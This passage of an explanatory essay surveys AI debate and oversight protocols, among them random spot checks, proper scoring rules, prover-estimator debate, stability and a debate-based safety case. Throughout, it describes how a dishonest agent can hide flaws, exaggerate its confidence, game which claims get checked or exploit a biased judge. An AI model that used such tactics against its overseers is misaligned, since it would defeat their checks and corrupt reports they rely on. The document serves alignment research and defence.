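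Having more errors in an argument helps a critic less than one might expect. Barnes and colleagues consider a critic who knows that an argument is wrong but has to guess which half to pursue at each stage. Each guess discards half of the remaining errors on average. If 8 of the argument's 1,024 smallest steps are false, about one error is left after three guesses, with seven guesses still to make. The critic ends on a false step less than 1% of the time.

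Random checks work well against an agent that is often wrong. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses them to test whether a company that runs a language model for customers is running it as promised. The number of checks needed depends on how often the company cheats, not on how many requests it handles. If it cheats on 10% of requests, and a check has only a 1% chance of detecting the cheating when it examines one of those requests, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company, even among billions of requests.

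Repeated checks also help against rare flaws. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on how companies train and run their models, argues that such checks deter cheating more than the detection rate in one round suggests. If an agent hides one flaw in every answer of 100 claims, five random checks per answer have a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw within 59 answers. But a customer who catches a company cheating can cancel the contract, while a training program usually just lowers the reward for one answer. Hiding the flaw then reduces the agent's reward by about 5% on average. Deterring the agent would require a penalty for a discovered flaw at least 19 times as large as its gain from an undiscovered one, and honest agents would receive the same penalty for accidental flaws.

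### Paying for stated probabilities

When false claims are simply counted, a mistake made at 60% confidence counts as much as one made at 99%. Under payment by stated odds, the mistake made at 99% costs more.

In Barnes and Christiano's example, a debater says 99.99% for a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. If only wins count, the debater wins 98 times in 100. Under Barnes and Christiano's logarithmic scoring rule, the exaggeration lowers the debater's score by an average of 0.086 points per claim.

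The penalty for exaggeration depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, the same exaggeration from 98% to 99.99% adds only 0.0004 to the average penalty, the square of the gap between the two figures. Both rules favour honesty, but the logarithmic rule penalises near-certainty much more heavily when it turns out to be wrong.

Even the logarithmic rule can take a long time to expose a hidden flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and nobody can locate it. An honest critic gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest agent might say 99.999%. On a randomly chosen step, the agent scores better 999 times in 1,000. The critic scores better on average, but it takes about 6,500 checks for its lead to reach twice the standard error.

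Probabilities for separate claims can also mislead if the claims depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest debater who knows that claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each claim 50% hides the conflict. They require debaters to answer each question on the assumption that the earlier answers in the same argument are correct. The honest debater then gives A 50%, and gives B 0% if A is true.

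The supervisor could check random inferences in the manuscript and penalize the agent by the Brier score for each. The calibrated agent's average penalty is 0.16 per check. The careless agent's is 0.34 if it says 80%, and 0.25 if it admits it is guessing. The supervisor doesn't need to limit the number of false claims, and the honest agent has no reason to change its probabilities.

The calibrated agent has a reason to make fewer claims, because every uncertain claim adds to its expected penalty. The supervisor could instead pay 0.25 per claim minus the Brier score, so that the agent earns 0.09 on average for each inference it states at 80% confidence. But an obvious truth would earn the full 0.25, which gives the agent a reason to pad its answer with obvious truths.

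Scores for individual claims also don't measure whether the conclusion is right. If the supervisor scored all 21 inferences, the calibrated agent's total penalty would average 3.36. A dishonest agent that states 21 necessary claims with 99% confidence, exactly one of them false, would have a total penalty of only 0.98, even though its conclusion fails.

### When the agent can influence what gets checked

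A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if the choice of claims to score is independent of the agent's report and of which claims are true. A critic breaks this condition. If it contests a false inference wherever it can, the calibrated agent receives a penalty of about 0.64 nearly every time, but could reduce the average to about 0.01 by giving every inference 1%. If the critic instead contests whichever claim carries the largest penalty, the agent does best by giving every claim 50%, which makes the penalty 0.25 whatever the critic chooses. In both cases, the agent gets a lower penalty by hiding what it believes.

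An agent can exploit a fixed rule for choosing which claim to check, even when no critic is involved. For example, a supervisor might always check the claim with the lowest stated probability. If an agent holds one claim at 60% and another at 90% and reports both honestly, the supervisor checks the first and the agent's expected penalty is 0.24. If the agent says 95% for the first claim, the supervisor checks the second instead, so the exaggeration goes unpenalized and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

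Economists met this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several possible actions and a manager then picks one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays for improving a forecast, but only for the developer the manager hires, so an honest expert earns nothing if the manager hires B. The expert can instead falsely lower B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

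Their solution has two parts. Every option must have some chance of selection, and the payment for the selected option is the ordinary score divided by that chance. For claims, if *s* is the score and *π* is the probability that the supervisor checks the claim, the agent's payment is

*s*/*π* if the supervisor checks the claim, and 0 otherwise

The average penalty for each claim is *π* × *s*/*π* = *s*, the same as if the supervisor always checked it. In the two-claim example, the supervisor could check the less confident claim 90% of the time and the more confident one 10% of the time. The honest agent's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If it says 95% for the claim it holds at 60%, the expected penalty rises to 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The agent can still change which claim the supervisor is likely to check, but it gains nothing by doing so.

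Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best choice if some option has no chance of selection. Two experts who disagree only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report, so whichever report pays best for one also pays best for the other, even though their honest reports would differ.

The proof assumes that experts care only about their average payment and consider each forecast separately. An expert who makes several forecasts may still gain by misleading others early and correcting them later.

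### A score multiplied by twenty

If a claim has a 5% chance of being checked, dividing its score by that chance multiplies the score by 20. An agent that gave a false claim 80% gets no penalty 95% of the time and a penalty of 12.8 the rest of the time. The average penalty is still 0.64, but the standard deviation is 4.4 times as large as the average. Training on such a noisy reward would take many more answers. The judge's mistakes are also multiplied by 20.

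Chen and colleagues show that if payments are limited to a fixed budget, each option needs a chance of at least its largest possible score divided by that budget. The decision maker can give any remaining probability to the option it prefers. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so if the supervisor never wants to charge more than 20, every claim needs at least a 5% chance. For 21 claims that adds up to 105%, which is impossible with a single check. With a limit of 42, each claim needs about 2.4%, which leaves the supervisor free to assign half of the total probability. If the chances can be arbitrarily close to zero, the largest payment has no limit.

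In business, the main obstacle is that nobody would believe a promise to choose at random. A manager who has learned that B is the better developer will not want to hire A just because a lottery picked A. An AI supervisor can keep this promise more easily, because an unlucky draw wastes only one check and software can run the lottery automatically.

### Charging the critic

If the critic still chooses which claim to examine, the supervisor can deduct points from its score for choosing. In the 2020 debate rules, Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends and the judge rules. If one will, that debater chooses the next claim. If both will, one of them, picked at random, chooses it.

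The payments discourage stalling. Without them, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it has control and keep the debate from ever reaching a claim the judge can understand. With payments, a debater with a circular argument has to pay for each repetition and never reaches a claim that supports the argument. An honest debater whose argument ends in checkable facts expects to win the payments back.

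A penalty for failed challenges discourages invented objections. If a successful challenge gains the critic 1 point and a failed one loses *c* points, challenging is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. Without a penalty, as Barnes and colleagues note, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. A penalty of 1 would raise that debater's threshold to 55%.

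Penalties do little to deter someone who expects to lose anyway. Barnes and colleagues proposed a version of cross-examination in which a team wins outright if it can distinguish an opponent's answer from an answer by that opponent's teammate. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team would guess once its chance of convincing the judge fell below 50%.

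A large penalty may also make critics miss more real flaws, because a critic that is only fairly sure of an error will stay silent. Elasky and colleagues found that critics with no training for the task wrongly endorsed 7% to 20% of the solutions. These critics invented objections less often, at rates of 0.8% to 1.7% on visual puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. For critics like these, a penalty would reduce the less common mistake but might increase the more common one. A penalty makes more sense for critics that have learned in training to condemn everything.

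Neither charge protects the calibrated agent from a critic that has found a real but harmless error. The critic knows that the inference about the manuscript is false, so it expects to win the challenge and avoid the penalty. A recursion payment would deter this critic only if it were at least as large as the prize, but a payment that large would also deter a critic that had found a fatal flaw.

The supervisor could change what earns the prize. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to review solutions to scientific problems, with a reward based on whether the answer was right before and after the review:

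| Answer before review | Answer after review | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A reviewer that finds a harmless error in a right answer gets the most reward by leaving the answer alone. If changing a wrong answer always corrected it and changing a right one always spoiled it, the reviewer should change an answer only when it thought the answer had less than a 41% chance of being right. But training a reviewer this way requires access to the right answers.

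### Letting the critic choose some of the checks

A mixed scheme uses the critic to find rare flaws and random checks to estimate how often the agent is wrong. In one version, a lottery decides whether the judge applies the single-claim rule to the critic's choice or draws ten claims at random and rejects if at least four are false. The table assumes that the critic recognises every false claim. The agent with a hidden flaw makes 21 necessary claims, exactly one of which is false.

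| How often the critic's choice decides | Calibrated agent loses | Agent with a hidden flaw loses | Careless agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 21% | 10% | 85% |
| 25% | 34% | 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Always | 99% | 100% | over 99.9% |

For each extra percentage point of hidden flaws caught, the calibrated agent loses about 0.87 points. The dishonest agent also loses less often than the calibrated one unless the critic's choice decides at least 93% of the time, at which point both nearly always lose. This is because the dishonest agent has only one false claim, while the calibrated agent has about four.

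The other version combines the critic's choice with the scoring method from decision markets. The critic names one of the 21 claims. Half the time the supervisor checks that claim, and otherwise it checks one of the 21 at random. The named claim therefore has a 52% chance of being checked, and each of the others has a 2.4% chance. The supervisor divides the checked claim's Brier score by that claim's chance of being checked. This makes the agent's average penalty the same whichever claim the critic names, so honest reporting remains the agent's best policy even against a critic that knows every answer.

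The critic changes how noisy the penalty is. For the agent with one hidden flaw, which states 99% for every claim, the average penalty is 0.98 with or without a critic. With random checks, the penalty's standard deviation is 4.4. A critic that names the false claim reduces this to 0.9, so training can detect the flaw from far fewer answers. A critic that names a true claim raises it to 6.3. For a calibrated agent with four false inferences, even a perfect critic raises the standard deviation, from 4.9 to 6.6, because it directs half the checks to one of the four.

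Since the critic can't change the agent's average penalty, it gains nothing on average if its reward is the agent's loss. The supervisor has to reward the critic separately, perhaps for each false claim it finds. The critic would again have a reason to look for harmless errors, but they would no longer raise the honest agent's average penalty.

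## What if the agent, not the critic, chooses?

A supervisor can also let the agent choose which claim to check. If the agent could simply pick one of its own claims, it would pick one it was sure of and nearly always pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate, which prevents this by making the critic first assign a probability to every claim. The agent then gains only if it finds a probability that is wrong. They call the agent the prover, and they call the critic the estimator because it never has to name a flaw.

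### One round of the debate

The debate opens with the agent's answer to a question and the estimator's probability for that answer. Each round then follows the same steps.

1. The agent says whether the estimator's current probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. The agent splits the current claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking the answers to the earlier ones as given.
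4. A computer draws a true-or-false answer for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out what the answers imply for the current claim.
5. If the agent said "too low", its reward is the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed. If it said "about right", it gets nothing.
6. The agent picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

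A human rules on the last claim, and this ruling replaces the computer's draw. The estimator loses whatever the agent gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human's ruling counts most.

Suppose the estimator gives the manuscript's dating a 30% probability, then gives each of the 21 inferences an independent 80% probability. Those figures imply a 99.9% probability for the dating. If the agent said 30% was too low, it gains an average of 0.70 times the stake for that round.

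The agent claims only that the right answers to 21 questions would support the dating. It doesn't have to assert that all 21 inferences are true, so it doesn't lose the debate if one is false.

### Doubt about a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose the agent defends a wrong conclusion with 20 necessary subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the single-claim rule, the critic has to guess and finds the flaw 5% of the time.

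The estimator can instead give the conclusion 0% and each subclaim 95%. The agent picks a subclaim and says that 95% is too low. It gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so its average gain is

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

The agent can pick any subclaim, but it gains nothing by choosing unless it knows something that the estimator's probabilities leave out. Similarly, a critic betting at the agent's stated odds gains nothing by choosing unless it knows something that those odds leave out. If the agent hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimator's probability that each new subclaim is false falls to about 1 in 400.

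The estimator also has to keep its probabilities consistent. Twenty independent subclaims at 95% would all be true 36% of the time, which contradicts the 0% it gave the conclusion. It therefore conditions each probability on the earlier answers. If the first 19 subclaims come out true, it gives the last one 0%, which makes the implied probability of the conclusion zero.

In general, the estimator needs probabilities that the agent can't distinguish from the truth, a form of outcome indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist and that the estimator can compute them by calling on the agent's abilities many times. Their proof builds the probabilities by gradient descent, correcting them wherever the agent can still detect an error. But every correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists,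 but it doesn't show that training would find one.

### Measuring how fragile a conclusion is

An honest agent faces the opposite danger. An estimator that wants to deny a correct conclusion can spread its dishonesty over many subclaims, so that each probability is only slightly wrong. Stability limits how much it can achieve this way. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within *ε* of the truth,

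error in the probability of the conclusion ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Suppose a drug is safe to approve only if four trials, each in a different group of patients, all reached the right result, and all four did. An estimator that gives each trial a 5% chance of being wrong can assume that the errors never coincide, which gives the approval a 20% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If any three correct trials were enough, the approval would be wrong only if at least two trials were wrong, and *ρ* would fall to 2.

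The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition of stability. The 2025 version limited the error in each probability given the earlier answers, and required the conclusion's error to be smaller than the largest error in any subclaim. This did not account for an estimator whose mistakes coincide. Such an estimator might assign a 5% chance that every inference about the manuscript is false and a 95% chance that its other figures hold. Each inference is then off by at most 5 points on average, but so is the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, *ρ* is therefore at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change.

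If *t* of the inferences are true and the conclusion needs at least *k* of them, the estimator has to make *t* − *k* + 1 true inferences false to overturn the conclusion. Spreading these failures evenly gives

*ρ* = *t* / (*t* − *k* + 1)

For the manuscript, *k* is 11. With 17 true inferences, seven would have to fail to undermine the dating, so *ρ* is 17/7, or about 2.4. An estimator that gives the dating 0% must then be wrong by at least 41 points on at least one inference. If the dating needed all 21 inferences and all were true, *ρ* would be 21, and an error of 4.8 points on each would be enough to give the dating 0%.

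The table shows how *ρ* varies with the number of true inferences when the dating needs a majority. The last column gives the reward that the protocol guarantees an agent that knows which inferences are true, if the human can judge each inference directly.

| True inferences | *ρ* | Answers with at least this many true | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 0.27 |
| 17 | 2.4 | 59% | 0.17 |
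| 15 | 3.0 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 13 | 4.3 | 98.6% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 11 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

The supervisor has to set *ρ* in advance because *ρ* also determines the stakes. A value of 2.4 covers only 59% of the calibrated agent's answers. A value that covers 98.6% of them cuts the guaranteed reward by about two thirds.

### How a lie catches up with the estimator

The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round. With *d* rounds before the human judgement, the opening payment is 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, the first round has a stake of 1/*ρ*ᵈ, and the human judgement has a stake of 1. For the manuscript with 17 true inferences and one round, these three amounts are 0.17, 0.41 and 1.

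The agent receives the opening payment if a random draw at the estimator's stated probability agrees with its answer. An honest estimator that knows the answer gives the dating 100%, so the agent collects 0.17. If the estimator gives it 0% instead, the agent loses the 0.17 and says that the estimate is too low. The estimator then has two main options.

- It can tell the truth about the inferences. They imply that the dating is right, which contradicts the 0%, and the agent gains 0.41.
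- It can remain consistent by understating the true inferences. Some inference is then at least 41 points too low. The agent picks it, the human finds it true, and the agent gains at least 0.41.

Either way, the estimator loses at least 0.24 more by lying than by being honest. In a longer debate, the estimator can delay the loss, but each delay raises the stakes by as much as stability allows the error to shrink.

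### The two theorems

*Completeness* means that an honest agent can secure a reward. It requires that the agent can answer every question in the debate correctly and that its argument is *ρ*-stable. Then, against any estimator, however powerful,

average reward ≥ 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

*Soundness* means that dishonesty doesn't pay. For any strategy the agent adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the agent to

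average reward < P(agent's answer is correct)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

where *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. An agent that is right 70% of the time can therefore expect at most 70% of the honest reward, plus *η*. This holds even if the agent's argument is unstable and neither side can answer the subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the theorems to describe where training should end up when the agent chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds. Suppose each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a share *ε* of questions, and both *η* and each side's distance from its best reply are below *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. The agent then gets less than a share 5*ε* of the questions wrong. For the manuscript with *ε* at 1%, the error rate is below 5%, but each side has to come within 0.0017 points of its best reply.

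### An agent that doesn't know which inferences are true

The completeness theorem assumes an agent that has the answer to every subclaim. The calibrated agent assigns only 80% confidence to each inference, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Whether it does worse depends on what information the estimator has.

If the estimator also gives each inference 80%, it gives the dating 99.9%. The agent then keeps almost all of the opening payment of 0.17 and averages zero in the later rounds whatever it disputes, so its four or so false inferences don't reduce its payoff. If the estimator pretends to give each inference 50%, the dating also comes out at 50%. The agent loses half the opening payment but gains an average of 0.30 from the human judgement.

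An estimator that knows the answers can mislead the agent by giving 0% to the dating and to the four false inferences, and 59% to each of the 17 true inferences, arranged so that exactly ten of them come out true. These figures are consistent with its denial of the dating. An agent that disputes whichever estimate is furthest from 80% picks a false inference and gains nothing, whereas picking an inference at random would gain it 0.33 on average. A low estimate from a well-informed estimator is evidence that an inference is false, so an agent that recognised the pattern would pick one of the inferences at 59% and gain 0.41.

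The protocol works best when the agent and the estimator know the same things. Irving made this point in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language summary of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). When asked what happens if the agent knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't, he replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator might also need to see the agent's thoughts. A much stronger agent could steer the debate toward arguments that the estimator can't assess.

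### Sound arguments that earn too little

Suppose the supervisor sets *ρ* at 2.4, but the dating really needs all 21 inferences, and all 21 are true. The estimator assigns 0% to the dating and 100% to exactly one inference being false, with each inference equally likely to be the false one. The agent can dispute only an error of 4.8 points, so it ends with 0.05 instead of 0.17.

An honest estimator would give the same probabilities if one inference were false and nobody could find it. The protocol can't distinguish a sound but delicate argument from one with a hidden flaw, so it stays safe by treating the sound one almost as if it were flawed. This explains a disagreement about how much progress the protocol represents.

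Barnes, who described the problem of hidden flaws in 2020, praised the technical work but wrote that it should not greatly change views on whether arguments with such flaws are a problem for debate. She argued that a supervisor could always have avoided false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments with the same structure, and she did not think the protocol did this for her original examples. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that, for many people, it should be a significant advance to know that hidden flaws threaten only the usefulness of debate.

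Barnes also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but *ρ* is then the number of steps. If each claim needs all ten of its subclaims and the debate has six levels, the guaranteed reward is one ten-millionth. A random path would reach a single false claim at the bottom about once in a million debates, so the protocol has no advantage here.

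Brown-Cohen and Irving hoped agents could make delicate arguments stable by backing each step with independent evidence and taking a majority vote. Von Neumann used this method to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, voting alone can't make these arguments stable. The estimator can deny all the evidence for one step at once, so a conclusion that needs 21 steps still has a *ρ* of at least 21. The agent has to find an argument whose conclusion survives the failure of whole steps. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have managed this more often if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

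### The cost of many claims side by side

The size of the estimator in the soundness theorem grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/*η*²

where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level and *n* is the length of the question. The exponential term arises because the estimator has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false answers. For 21 subclaims, there are about 2.1 million combinations, and 2^(3*q*) is about 10¹⁹. The margin *η* of 0.0017 multiplies this by a further 350,000.

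This is an upper limit on what the estimator needs, and a practical estimator may need far less. A language model that recognises that 21 inferences are independent doesn't have to list every combination. But the proof doesn't guarantee that such shortcuts work.

The agent can shrink the exponential term by grouping its inferences. If it forms three groups of seven, decides each group by majority, and then decides the date by a majority of the groups, the term falls from 10¹⁹ to about 2 million. The dating is still right 99.7% of the time. However, the extra level adds a round. If the 17 true inferences split into six, six and five, *ρ* is 2.5, and the guaranteed reward falls from 0.17 to 0.064.

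Deeper trees reduce the reward further. With six levels and *ρ* at 2.5, the reward is 1/610. This is much better than finding a hidden flaw once in a million debates, but it is small compared with the noise. If the agent ends each debate by disputing a correct estimate of 80%, the final judgement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. It would then take about 240,000 debates for the honest reward to stand out by two standard errors.

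### Errors by the human judge

Letting the agent choose also gives it, rather than the critic, the chance to exploit the judge's mistakes. An agent that can predict those mistakes can steer the debate toward one.

Charlie Steiner, a reader of the 2025 summary, raised the problem of a judge who always finds gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. The estimator could predict the judge's rulings instead of the truth. But a biased judge's rulings needn't be consistent with each other, so the agent could choose subclaims for which the predicted rulings contradict the estimate for the main claim. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting itself. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue and said it might be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of it.

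### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles. They used multiple-choice questions about long reading passages, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The agent and the estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter model. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge, using a majority vote over several checks.

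The estimator trained after every batch of debates, using the Brier score. The agent trained once every five batches, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. This schedule follows the theoretical recommendation to give the estimator time to respond to each version of the agent.

Neither the estimator nor the agent learned steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The agent's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

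A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The agent's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though its input included the passage. Stability and consistency mean very little if the subclaims don't bear on the conclusion.

Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their results do show that good incentives are not enough. But their models struggled to break down a claim and judge a subclaim, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that can do both. They also kept the debates shallow and never planted hidden flaws, which are the reason for using the protocol. Because the agent barely changed during training, the experiment can't show whether honesty or obfuscation would have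 been rewarded.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, an older approach that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids hidden flaws by having the agent write out every step in a form that a human could judge. Both debaters can predict how a human would rule on each step, so the critic can find any error. The human checks only the one step that the critic names, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

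In the simplest version, the critic still chooses and a single wrong step loses the debate, as under the single-claim rule. The version for uncertain judgements is better for a calibrated agent because the critic contests the agent's stated probability instead of the claim itself. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study for a clear flaw in its methods. It states a 75% probability that a human would see the flaw. If the critic objects, a group of human raters judges the study, and the agent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

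Under this rule, a critic gains nothing by finding a judgement of the agent's that some people dispute, if the agent predicted the disagreement. However, the method works only for questions the judge can ask repeatedly. A judge can test whether 80% of experts would accept an inference about the manuscript's binding, but the inference itself is either true or false.

This version also needs a form of stability. A number *K* limits how far changes in the human answers can move the final result, much as *ρ* does for subclaims. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², and the constants are large. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol as written allows an error of only a sixth of a percentage point in the agent's probability, and checking that takes about 20 million samples.

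The main drawback is that the agent has to produce the entire argument. For a pull request, this means documentation that answers every possible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if a model relies on rules of thumb learned from its training data, an argument that a human could follow might have to be about as long as the training data itself. Prover-estimator debate gives up some sound arguments so that the agent doesn't have to write everything out.

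### Stability in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a sealed data centre on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and sends out a report. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

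The case depends on four claims: training has brought both debaters close to their best play, the system rarely gives wrong answers at that point, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and a few errors can't cause a disaster in the setting where the system is used.

Stability supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human to judge every path. Such a debate would be wildly impractical to run, and training can only approximate it. The developer therefore has to show that small errors in the probabilities wouldn't change the outcome. UK AISI, where Buhl and Pfau work, leaves the box for evidence on this point blank in its online version of the safety case because the team didn't yet know how to support it.

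Buhl and colleagues argue that a failure of stability would make the system less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol would not answer unstable questions. The theorems don't quite establish this, because they limit the agent's average reward over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the theorems do not prove that the judge can identify the right side in every debate. A developer could see from a low average reward that training had failed, but would need some other way to decide which answers to discard.

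Nobody knows how often research questions have stable arguments. Pfau has suggested a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook proves one theorem using another, before a judge who can't see the proof that they can see. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like for such a question.
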